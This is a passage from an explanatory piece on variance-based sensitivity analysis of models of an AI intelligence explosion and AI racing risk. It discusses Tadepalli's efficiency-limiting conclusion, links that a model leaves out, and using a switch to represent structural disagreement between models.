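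Tadepalli also concludes that anyone who wants to prevent an explosion should limit efficiency. The argument rests on the model's requirement that both ratios exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The index of 0.45 isn't enough to support it, since an input can be very uncertain and still be a poor thing to regulate. At the central estimates, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion, whereas capability returns would have to fall by about 70 percent. If efficiency returns are 2.52, the top of their estimated range, they would have to fall by about 60 percent. The required reduction therefore depends on the value of efficiency returns, which is also the input that most needs to be measured.

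### Links that the model leaves out

The indices can't show that a model omits something important, because they always account for all the variance the model produces. Suppose the analyst with three uncertain side effects had never thought of racing and had left R at 0.20. The technique would then raise risk only when deployment and capability both responded, so the chance of harm would be 25 percent instead of 50. For the sign of the effect, deployment and capability would each have a first-order index of one third, and their interaction would account for the last third. These shares add up to 1, as they would if the model included racing.

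Tadepalli acknowledges that the model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but omits the computing power they need for experiments, which might be one of the main obstacles to an explosion. Sampling from the six inputs cannot show how much this omission matters. Jackson and colleagues note that people disagree about the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the parameter values.

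An analyst who knows about a disagreement over model structure can include it by adding a switch that selects one of the models in each draw. In the first of the earlier influence diagrams, the rival responds to the technique, and in the second, to the leader's deployment. If the leader adopts the technique and holds deployment at 0.50, risk rises in the first diagram and falls in the second, so the switch alone would decide the sign of the net effect. With the other numbers fixed, the switch would have an index of 1, and research on what rivals respond to would be worth more than a better estimate of any probability in either diagram.
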